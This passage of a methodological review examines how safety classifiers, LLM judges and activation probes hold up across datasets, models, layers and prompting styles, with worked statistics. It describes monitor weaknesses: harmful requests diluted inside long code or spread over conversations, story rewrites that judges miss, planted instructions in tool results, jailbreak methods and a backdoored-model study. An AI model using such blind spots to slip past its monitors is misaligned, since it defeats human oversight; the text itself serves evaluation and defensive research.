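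Clinical guidance recommends reporting results for every cluster, along with a measure of how much they vary. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives an example of why a change in AUC needs careful interpretation. A model for patients with brain injuries had an AUC of 0.740 in the trial used to develop it and 0.779 in a second trial. Most of the improvement occurred because the patients in the second trial were more varied and therefore easier to tell apart. A risk classifier could appear to transfer perfectly for the same reason if the new test set contrasts flagrantly harmful requests with recipes and small talk.

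For combining the results, de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, reject a simple average, because it ignores both the uncertainty within each cluster and the variation between clusters. They use a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the clusters as a sample from a wider population and estimates how much performance varies across it. From this they calculate a prediction interval, a range likely to contain the result in one new cluster:

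interval = mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true performance between clusters, SE is the standard error of the mean, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of clusters shrinks. Adding more cases from the same clusters reduces SE but does not change τ.

Fomin does not report such an interval, but the published figures allow a rough one. Across the six entirely malicious datasets, the held-out probe on Llama-3.1-8B had sensitivities of 42.8%, 55.8%, 71.4%, 79.4%, 90.8% and 98.9%. On the log-odds scale, which keeps the interval between 0 and 100%, their mean is 1.50 and their standard deviation is 1.72. The sampling error within each dataset is small enough to ignore here. With six clusters *t* is 2.78, and the 95% prediction interval for a seventh malicious dataset runs from about 3% to over 99%. Although the estimate uses more than 23,000 malicious prompts,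 it gives almost no information about the probe's sensitivity on the next source.

De Jong and colleagues also caution that no current method can reliably estimate the variation between clusters when there are fewer than ten. The COVID-19 study has slightly fewer than ten, and most comparisons of source models or annotator pools would have far fewer. With so few groups, the separate results for each group are more informative than any summary of them.

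## Outputs from different models

Replacing a model can affect a classifier in two ways. The text it classifies may come from a new source model or, if the classifier is a linear probe, the activations it takes as input may come from a new host model. A new host changes every activation the probe receives, even when the text is identical. Both changes happen at once when a company runs a probe on the same model that writes the answers and then replaces that model.

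### Text classifiers and new source models

A text classifier can run on any model's outputs, so researchers can test whether a frozen classifier transfers by giving it outputs from a new source and comparing its labels with human ones. Models write differently even when their outputs are equally harmful, and such differences affect LLM judges. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), small changes to outputs, such as changes of style, raised a judge's false negative rate by as much as 0.24 without changing how safe the outputs were. With that increase, a judge that normally catches 90% of harmful outputs would catch 66%.

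The wording of a judge's instructions can also matter more for some source models than for others. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares twelve versions of a judging prompt with the same LLM judge. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread of 24.2 points, compared with an average spread of 13.4 across six source models. Most of the variation came from rewordings that kept the prompt's structure and framing. Wording matters for interpretable classifiers too, as the reworded extraction prompt of Lyu and colleagues showed.

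*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests LLM judges against human labels on outputs from several models. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and collected outputs from Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, using direct prompting and four jailbreak methods (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, BoN and PAIR). People rated each output from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these ratings with the verdicts of four fine-tuned LLM judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3).

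For the main comparison, the team kept 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of attack and source model. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge had an AUC of 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE and 0.64 under GCG. The effect of an attack also depended on the source model. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama's outputs and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. The researchers conclude that judges in this kind of evaluation do "no better than a random coin flip" on average.

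Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. It gives the number of human labels as both 6,442 and 6,642. The second must be right, since the team labelled 2,370 outputs and hired labellers labelled 4,272. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are swapped. The paper says that each higher rating has fewer outputs, so the top three of the five ratings, which count as harmful, can hold at most 60% of the data. Average judge accuracy before the team removed hard requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption.

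### A test set made only of flagged outputs

These slips do not affect the main result, but the choice of outputs to label does. To limit cost, the team first ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, on every output and sent human annotators only those it flagged as harmful. Most outputs were refusals or irrelevant text, and BoN can produce up to 10,000 outputs for one request. As a result, the only harmless outputs in the test set are ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged as harmful.

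Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the screening judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. It flags 90 harmful outputs and 45 harmless ones, so it classifies 945 of the 1,000 outputs (94.5%) correctly. Now suppose people label only the 135 flagged outputs, and a researcher draws a sample from them with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs to test a second judge whose verdicts are identical to the first judge's. The second judge classifies every output in the sample as harmful, so its accuracy is 50%.

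Real judges don't agree perfectly, and the score depends on how many errors they share. Each judge in the table below flags 90 harmful and 45 harmless outputs in total, so each is 94.5% accurate.

| Errors in common with the screening judge | Harmful outputs flagged, of the 90 the screening judge flagged | Harmless outputs flagged, of the 45 the screening judge flagged | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on a balanced flagged sample |
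|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 45 | 94.5% | 50% |
| Most | 88 | 40 | 94.5% | 54% |
| Some | 85 | 27 | 94.5% | 67% |
| No more than by chance | 81 | 2 | 94.5% | 93% |

An average accuracy of 53% or 57% could therefore come from judges that are usually right but make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT. The judges do seem to share mistakes, since one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that the other three all got wrong. This comparison covers only the same flagged outputs, so it doesn't measure how often the judges agree on the rest.

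The selection doesn't explain the low AUCs as well. It lowers AUC too, because it removes the easy harmless outputs, but probably by less. If the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the screening judge in the example has an AUC of 0.98 on all outputs and about 0.88 on the ones it flags. JailJudge's AUCs of 0.48 to 0.64 are well below that. However, an LLM judge often gives nearly the same extreme score to most of the outputs it flags, which makes the bell-curve estimate unreliable. JailJudge is probably weak on Llama's outputs, but we can't estimate how weak from this study.

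*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a much better result on a sample that was not limited to flagged outputs. On 596 human-labelled completions from HarmBench's validation set, a dedicated safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity of 0.974. The three general chat models that Gao tested as judges made the opposite error, missing harmful completions. The outputs in the two studies also differ in other ways, so sampling may not explain the whole difference. But labelling only flagged outputs makes it impossible to tell how many harmful outputs the screening judge missed.

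The study has solid evidence that its screening judge, StrongREJECT, has low precision, since people considered 78% of the labelled alarms harmless. Many safety evaluations count an attack as successful if a judge flags at least one output, so an attack that produces thousands of outputs can seem to succeed because of false alarms. In one of the study's comparisons, BoN had the highest success rate before the team multiplied the rates by the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The corrected rates may be too low because they leave out harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed.

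Precision depends partly on how common harmful outputs are, and these may be very rare when a method produces thousands of attempts. Low precision therefore does not show that StrongREJECT works badly on unfamiliar models.

The study offers suggestive evidence that accuracy depends on the pairing of attack and source model. The balanced set has an average of 137 outputs for each of the 20 pairings. Even if the outputs were independent, the difference between 45% and 58% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Many outputs answer the same 100 requests, which widens the margin, and the two figures are examples picked from 80 (four judges on 20 pairings). The screening may also have let through harder cases for some models than for others. Such interactions are still reasonable to expect, and a study that varied only the attack or only the source model could not find them.

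### Labelling some of the unflagged outputs

The team could have repaired the design by labelling a random sample of the unflagged outputs and giving each one more weight. In the example, 865 outputs are unflagged and ten of them are harmful. If people label 100 of the 865 at random, each stands for 8.65 outputs. In general, an output that had a probability π of being chosen for labelling gets a weight of 1/π, and

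estimated sensitivity = total weight of harmful outputs that the judge flags / total weight of all harmful outputs

The same weights give the false positive rate if one counts harmless outputs instead. They also work for any other judge run on the labelled outputs, even if it disagrees with the screening judge.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. The screening judge's estimated sensitivity is 100% if the 100 unflagged outputs include no harmful ones, 91% if they include one, and 84% if they include two. The chance of finding none is about 29% with 100 outputs and about 0.2% with 400. Researchers can also use their labels more efficiently by sampling a larger share of the outputs that at least one judge flagged and a smaller share of those that no judge flagged, as long as they record each output's probability of being chosen.

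Labelling 100 unflagged outputs for each of the 20 pairings would have taken 2,000 labels. The team used 5,205 labels on false alarms, so it could have labelled these outputs in place of some false alarms. The estimates for single pairings would still have been uncertain, but each source model would have had 500 labelled unflagged outputs.

### Why a probe's weights belong to one host

A probe's score is a weighted sum of the host's activations. With *h* for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant,

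score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The weights cannot be applied to another model if the lists have different lengths. These range from 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Matching lengths don't solve the problem, because training gives no particular meaning to any position in the list, so two models could represent the same information along different axes.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and that in model A, risky prompts have activations near (3, 1) and safe ones near (1, 3). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives about 2 for risky prompts and −2 for safe ones. Model B has the same points rotated by 90 degrees, so its risky prompts are near (−1, 3) and its safe ones near (−3, 1). The old probe gives about −4 for both, even though the two groups are as far apart as in model A and a new probe could easily separate them.

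Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, but the moved probes performed no better than chance. For unrelated models, then, researchers can usually test only refit transfer.

The angle between two probes' weights is also uninformative when the probes come from unrelated models. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, reported almost no similarity between probe directions in different models, but added a note in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The comparison would not be meaningful even with correct code, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the two probes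 would look equally unrelated if the models represented harm in the same way but along different axes.

### Translating between hosts

A probe trained on one model can work on an unrelated model without retraining if researchers first translate the activations into a common form, for example by learning a mapping from one model to the other. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) does this with two very small models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M. Probes moved to the larger model worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets but not on those about code or language, where retraining the probes on the larger model restored their performance.

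Bakker and Louizos avoid learning a mapping. They run the same few hundred example prompts, called anchors, through every model. They then describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors, using the activations from all layers:

angle between *u* and *v* = arccos(*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|))

Rotating all the points together does not change the angles between them. In the two-number case, the angle between risky and safe prompts is about 53 degrees in both models. With 600 anchors, every model produces a list of 600 angles in the same order, so a probe with one weight per anchor can run on any model's list. Each weight corresponds to a text that a person can read, but similarity to that text is a weak reason for calling something harmful.

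In the safety test, six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and an LLM judge, Llama Guard 3, provided the reference labels by marking each answer safe or unsafe. Each model wrote its own answers, so moving a probe to another model changed both the model whose activations it read and the model that wrote the answers. Llama Guard 3 may also have been less accurate on some models' answers.

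| | BeaverTails (AUC) | Toxic-chat (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe trained on the same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Anchor probe trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchor probe moved unchanged from another of the six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| The same, moved to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| The same, moved to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| The same, moved to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

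For each new model, Bakker and Louizos used the probe that had worked best on the other labelled models in the group, without looking at the new model's labels. Within the original group, the probes kept much of their ranking ability. Their sensitivity at a false positive rate of 10%, a measure closer to how an operator would use a probe, fell more. On models from outside the group, the results ranged from good to barely better than chance. The BeaverTails figures for those models are also very uncertain, because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their answers were unsafe, which would be between two and ten answers in a test set of 200.

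A probe can fail to transfer to a new model even when that model contains the information the probe needs. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict, partway through a solution, whether a model would solve a maths problem. These probes had an AUC of about 0.52 when applied to GPT-OSS-20B without refitting, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79.

### From a base model to its successors

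Developers often train a new model from an existing one, in which case the new model's activations start out with the same axes as the existing model's. Tsatsos cites an earlier example, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Directions for detecting the misbehavior carried over between models built on the same base model, but not between models built on different ones.

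In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested harmful-request probes on four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. The hold-out tests kept each type of prompt together with its counterpart. Tsatsos then applied each base model's probe to its successors without changing the probe's weights or the scaling of the activations.

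| Base model | AUC on base | Change on distilled model | Change on chat model | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The AUC hardly changed, and in most cases it rose. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053, although the probes were much less accurate there to begin with (0.669 to 0.840).

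The last two columns give the angle by which the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned. Simple geometry suggests that a turn of 35 degrees causes only a modest loss. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the distance between them, which is 82% at 35 degrees. For the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on the model itself had an AUC of 0.930. Reducing the separation to 82% would lower that to about 0.886, and the transferred probe scored 0.897. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, and most of them turned by similar amounts, so distillation seems to shift the model's activations in general rather than its representation of harm in particular. For an auditor, measuring the angle is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

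The AUC results do not show that the threshold transfers. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. The ranking barely changed, so the scores had probably shifted upwards together. An operator who kept the old threshold after switching to a distilled model could get many more false alarms, even though the AUC was the same. The experiment supports reusing the probes with a recalibrated threshold more strongly than reusing them unchanged.

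The experiment is also narrow. It uses prompts without responses, so it does not involve a new source model. All the base models are from the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 families, and all the distilled models were made with one recipe. Tsatsos gave every model the bare prompt so that the tokens would match, but a deployed chat model receives the prompt inside a chat format. A preliminary run included models trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations were almost identical to the base models', so they were no test of whether a probe still works after a real change.

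Moving a classifier built on SAE features to a new model also means moving the SAE, which was trained on a single model. Tsatsos cites Connor Kissane and colleagues, who applied SAEs trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. This worked almost perfectly on Mistral-7B and poorly on the first Gemma 2B. Andrey Galichin and colleagues found that features from the base model stay relevant in the chat model but activate in different patterns. A feature's name may therefore need rechecking on the new model, even if the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

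### Refitting on a new host

Refitting lets a probe work on an unrelated host, but the probe may then fail on different inputs. The clearest case is the InjecAgent result mentioned earlier, in which Fomin's probe flagged 98.9% of the prompts with Llama-3.1-8B as its host and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Each prompt is a conversation with an ordinary request, a tool call and a tool result containing a planted instruction. Fomin trained a separate probe for each host on the same collection of other datasets, so the failure on Qwen involves both refit transfer and a new dataset.

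The choice of layer can matter almost as much as the choice of model. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% of the conversations when it read layer 50 and 64.8% when it read the last layer. A probe on SAE features from layer 50 caught all of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share caught ranged from 72.1% to 100% across seven combinations of layer and text position. The result for Qwen-3.5-2B comes from only one combination, which is not enough to conclude that Llama represents planted instructions and the small Qwen model does not.

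The text also differed slightly between hosts, because Fomin inserted the tool descriptions in each model's own format for calling tools. And all the InjecAgent conversations are malicious, while none of the five entirely benign datasets consists of tool-use conversations. A probe that flagged every conversation with tools would catch 100% of InjecAgent, and one that flagged none of them would catch 0%, without either having to recognise a planted instruction. The two extreme results could therefore come from opposite responses to an unfamiliar format.

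Researchers could find out by adding tool-use conversations without a planted instruction and measuring, on each host, whether the malicious conversations score higher than these. If the AUC were high on both hosts, the Qwen probe would only need a different threshold. If it were near 0.5 on both, the 98.9% would not be evidence of attack detection.

### Tests on newer models

Most of this evidence concerns open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. The newest host models in Fomin's experiments are two small Qwen 3.5 models from February 2026. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out proprietary models because companies change or withdraw them without notice, and because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Researchers outside the companies can't train probes on proprietary models without access to the models' activations.

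*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models understand and respond to risks in settings such as robotics, used GPT-5 to score answers from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two small models. It then repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5 and with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Changing the judge moved no model's score by more than 1.5 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its largest increase on both parts of the benchmark to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but this was only 1.5 points and may be chance. The judges had reference answers and fixed criteria, which probably helped them agree. The comparison tests whether LLM judges agree, not whether they are accurate, since all three could make the same mistakes on a new model's outputs.

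None of these studies compares a classifier's labels with human labels on outputs from a 2026 frontier model, and none tests a list of readable features on a new source model. Such a test would need many outputs if the new model is usually safe. If 1.5% of its responses are harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 15 harmful responses. A classifier that caught 13 of them would have an estimated sensitivity of 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%. Researchers can get more harmful responses by using prompts chosen to elicit them, but then both the prompting style and the source model have changed.

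## Different prompting styles

Researchers who test a classifier on new prompting styles may change the prompt that elicits an output, the output itself, or the prompt of a language model inside the classifier. A new eliciting prompt produces a new output, which may be more or less harmful and needs a new label. Researchers can rewrite an output as a list or a story without changing its risk, so the old reference label still applies. Rewording the prompt inside the classifier changes neither the text being classified nor its risk, so any change in the verdict is due to the classifier. If the classifier labels prompts instead of responses, the eliciting prompt is the text to classify, and researchers can restyle it as they would an output.

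### Rewriting outputs without changing their risk

A paired test of output style has four steps:

1. Collect risky and safe outputs that already have reference labels.
2. Rewrite each one in several styles, keeping its content.
3. Have people label the new versions without seeing the old labels, and set aside any whose risk has changed.
4. Run the frozen classifier on every version and compare its verdicts on the same item.

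Because each item is compared with itself, differences in topic can't affect the result. If *b* items go from a right verdict to a wrong one, *c* go from wrong to right, and there are *n* items,

change in error rate = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

If style made no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. McNemar's exact test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

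*Know Thy Judge* runs this kind of test on four LLM judges. The team took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from a set in which three people had labelled each response. A language model then rewrote all 100 as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. New human labels matched the old ones for every bullet-point and story version and for 99% of the news versions. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful outputs the judge missed, then the share of harmless outputs it flagged.

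| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

Bullet points made little difference, but stories caused three of the judges to miss more harmful outputs. The counts are small. The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of 50 harmful stories, compared with six of the originals. That increase is hard to attribute to chance, since an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 at most, however many verdicts changed in the other direction. WildGuard went from one miss to six (a rise of 10 percentage points, although the paper's text gives 12). Even if no verdict improved, the p-value is 0.06, so this result is only suggestive.

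The same three judges also raised fewer false alarms on stories, as though the scores of all stories had moved down. A rough calculation can show how much of the loss a new threshold might recover. If the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow two bell curves of equal width,

AUC = Φ((*z*(sensitivity) − *z*(false positive rate))/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, and *z* finds the point for a given share. For ShieldGemma, the implied AUC is 0.82 on the originals and 0.81 on the stories, so it may need only a lower threshold for stories. For the HarmBench classifier it falls from 0.92 to 0.85, which suggests that the judge also ranks stories less well. With 50 outputs in each class, these figures are only approximate.

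The rewriting model is also a new source model, and its habits could affect a judge in any style. This is less of a concern because the bullet-point versions came from the same model and caused almost no trouble. A plain paraphrase in the original style would be a better control. It would also help if annotators graded severity, since a story can still count as harmful under a yes/no label while leaving out the detail that made the original flagrant. The paper acknowledges that some of the judges may have trained on these responses or similar ones, so the error rates on the originals may be too low.

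### Tracing a changed verdict to its features

With an interpretable classifier, a paired test can also show why a verdict changed. For a weighted list,

change in score = sum over features of (weight × change in the feature's value)

If someone rewrites numbered instructions for misuse as one paragraph, the toy classifier from the first section lets the response pass. The whole change in score comes from the ordered-steps feature, so the remedy is to define that feature better.

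In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) applied this equation to linear classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the classifiers to harmful and harmless prompts, froze them, and then altered the test prompts, for example by adding irrelevant context, wrapping the prompt in a new format, or making small edits to wording and punctuation. Each altered prompt kept its original label.

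For each prompt, they selected features that changed a lot, and in the same direction, across several versions, then measured how far these features moved the classifier's score on other versions. The average contribution was 0.240 for Gemma and 0.370 for Llama, compared with 0.022 on both models for other features with similar weights. The selected features also contributed about twice as much as the features with the largest weights, so someone who reviewed only those in such a classifier would miss many that respond to a new format. Twenty selected features accounted for 43% of the total contribution on Gemma and 56% on Llama, so a reviewer who knows which features to check could explain about half of the change with only twenty.

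Mei and Ma also compared the alterations across 27 SAEs from eight language models. In all 27, added context and format wrappers changed the features more than small edits did. Synonyms and new punctuation are therefore a fairly easy test for a classifier. However, the size of the difference depends on how much text is added, and a large change in the features does not necessarily change the classification.

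### New eliciting prompts need new labels

A model may refuse a direct request but answer the same request when it is framed as a story. The two responses then differ in harm as well as style, so the label for one may not apply to the other.

Reusing harm labels from one prompting style in another can make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 direct requests get harmful responses. When researchers put the same requests in a fictional frame, those 100 still get harmful responses, and so do another 200. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in both styles flags 180 of the 200 newly harmful responses and 35 of the 700 harmless ones. If the researchers reuse the old labels, all 215 count as false alarms among 900 supposedly harmless responses, and the false positive rate appears to rise from 5% to 24%.

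New labels correct this error, but they don't explain a real loss of accuracy. The classifier may be misreading the narrative form of the new responses, or the responses may contain a kind of harm that direct requests never produced. Researchers can separate these explanations by rewriting the new responses in the old style and having people check that the risk is unchanged. If accuracy then rises to its earlier level, the narrative form caused the loss. Each request should appear in every style, so that no style gets the more dangerous topics. Every source model should also receive each request in each style, because the effect of a style can depend on the model.

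### Long prompts and conversations

Developers often build classifiers using short prompts, while users may paste in whole documents or spread a request over many messages. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how well probes work in such cases. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and synthetic conversations, but only one probe was also trained on very long prompts. The team set the probes' thresholds using only short prompts.

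In the table, "lookalikes" are harmless cybersecurity prompts or conversations that resemble attacks, and "ordinary" prompts are mostly unrelated coding requests. The last row is an LLM judge.

| Classifier | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn | Flagged, short ordinary | Flagged, short lookalikes | Flagged, long ordinary | Flagged, multi-turn lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
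| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
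| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a judging prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The first probe misses nearly every long attack because of the way it combines the tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. It scores each token separately and takes the average:

score = (1/*n*) × sum of (*w* · *h*) over the *n* tokens

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, so its average score is 4. If the request is placed inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the average for the whole prompt is −0.9997, almost exactly the −1 that the code would score alone. The long prompts in the study were roughly this size.

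The second probe learns its weights in the same way but uses the highest value of a running average over the text. Harmless tokens can no longer hide a request, and the share of long attacks missed falls to 1.7%. However, longer texts have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent chance *q* of triggering one, the chance for a text of *n* tokens would be 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. With *q* at one in ten million, that is 0.01% for 1,000 tokens and 8.6% for 900,000. In the experiment, the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%.

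For conversations, the running average misses only 5.4% of attacks, compared with 63.3% for the simple average, but it flags 75.4% of the lookalikes. Under the bell-curve assumption, the implied AUC is about 0.74 for the running average and 0.77 for the simple average, so the running average mostly reduces missed attacks by raising more false alarms. Adding conversations to the training data evidently did not solve the problem either, since the simple average's high miss rate came after training on them. The malicious purpose in these conversations emerges only over several messages, and a linear probe that scores tokens one at a time may have trouble combining the evidence.

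The attention probes learn which tokens to weight most heavily. Training one on long prompts cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling attention probe, which uses the highest score in a sliding window of ten tokens, came close to this result without long training prompts. Both pass the activations through a small neural network first, so a person can no longer read how the inputs combine.

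Kramár and colleagues made the long attacks by placing short harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of code, but these requests differed from those in the short test set. A paired test, scoring the same request with and without the code, would have isolated the effect of length. The difference between 13.7% and 99.1% is much too large for the choice of requests to explain, but that choice may explain smaller differences in the table. The percentages for multi-turn lookalikes are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations. If so, 8.2% is five conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 18%.

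### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

A classifier that seems to recognise harm can be relying on style instead. If every harmful example is a command and every harmless one is a question, the classifier can predict the label from the form of the sentence. Matched harmless examples remove this clue because they share the topic and wording of the harmful ones but differ in what makes those harmful. XSTest contains such matched prompts, including the ones mentioned earlier about killing a process and killing a person.

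*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports a result by Schwarz (2026). A linear probe had an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful and harmless prompts came from separate sources. On pairs matched in topic and surface form, the AUC fell to between 0.590 and 0.690 across three model families. The probe's direction runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, so it captures any difference between the two groups, including topic and phrasing. Most of its success on prompts from separate sources must have depended on such differences. A probe fitted to matched pairs might find a better direction, so the low AUC does not prove that the activations lack information about harm.

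Probes fitted to matched examples do much better. In Balani and Panda's own experiment, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained and tested on English XSTest prompts, had an AUC of 0.997. They split the prompts at random, so prompts of the same type appeared in both training and testing. When Tsatsos held out whole types, the four base-model probes scored only 0.878 to 0.931. The two experiments also used different host models and read the activations differently, but the random split probably accounts for some of the gap.

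A classifier that uses only the text of the prompt is a useful baseline. Using prompt length alone, Balani and Panda got an AUC of 0.688 on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a common pairing, but only 0.534 on XSTest. The best text classifier that Tsatsos tried on XSTest, which counts short sequences of characters, reached 0.728. The probes scored well above that, so they picked up something beyond spelling. On OR-Bench, where the harmful and harmless prompts are not matched, the same text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B beat the text classifier by only 0.03.

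The OR-Bench results also show that harmless prompts cause far more false alarms when they sound alarming. At the default threshold, the four probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, as mentioned earlier, but only 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. The probes for Gemini have the same weakness, although the difference is smaller. A probe's overall false positive rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of harmless prompts. If a probe flags 1% of ordinary prompts and 35% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, its overall rate is 1.3% when one harmless prompt in 100 sounds alarming and 4.4% when one in ten does.

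Tsatsos then tried a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, it caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts, depending on the model. These shares are lower than at the default threshold, so the new threshold must have been higher. That would be surprising for prompts the probe had never seen, given its accuracy on held-out XSTest prompts. Tsatsos probably set the threshold on the probe's training prompts, which would explain the result because a probe with thousands of weights gives its training examples unusually extreme scores. If so, some of the loss is due to overfitting, and a threshold set on held-out XSTest prompts would have carried over better. OR-Bench also has its own standard of harm, because its labels come from the benchmark's moderation process.

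Translation is another change of wording that can make matched examples harder. Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them, unchanged, on machine translations into nine languages. With AdvBench and Alpaca, the AUC stayed at 0.977 or above in every language on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With XSTest, it was 0.993 in French, 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. A second host, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave a similar pattern. The two conditions have different harmful prompts as well as different harmless ones, so the harmless examples may not explain the whole contrast. (The paper describes XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe, which must be a slip, since they are the harmful class.)

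Poor translations could have made safe and unsafe prompts harder to tell apart, and no person checked that each translated prompt still fit its label. Instead, the researchers translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The Amharic prompts matched least closely, so the low AUC in Amharic is hard to interpret. But the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched about equally well, and the drop in AUC from the easier set to XSTest was 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality alone probably doesn't explain that difference.

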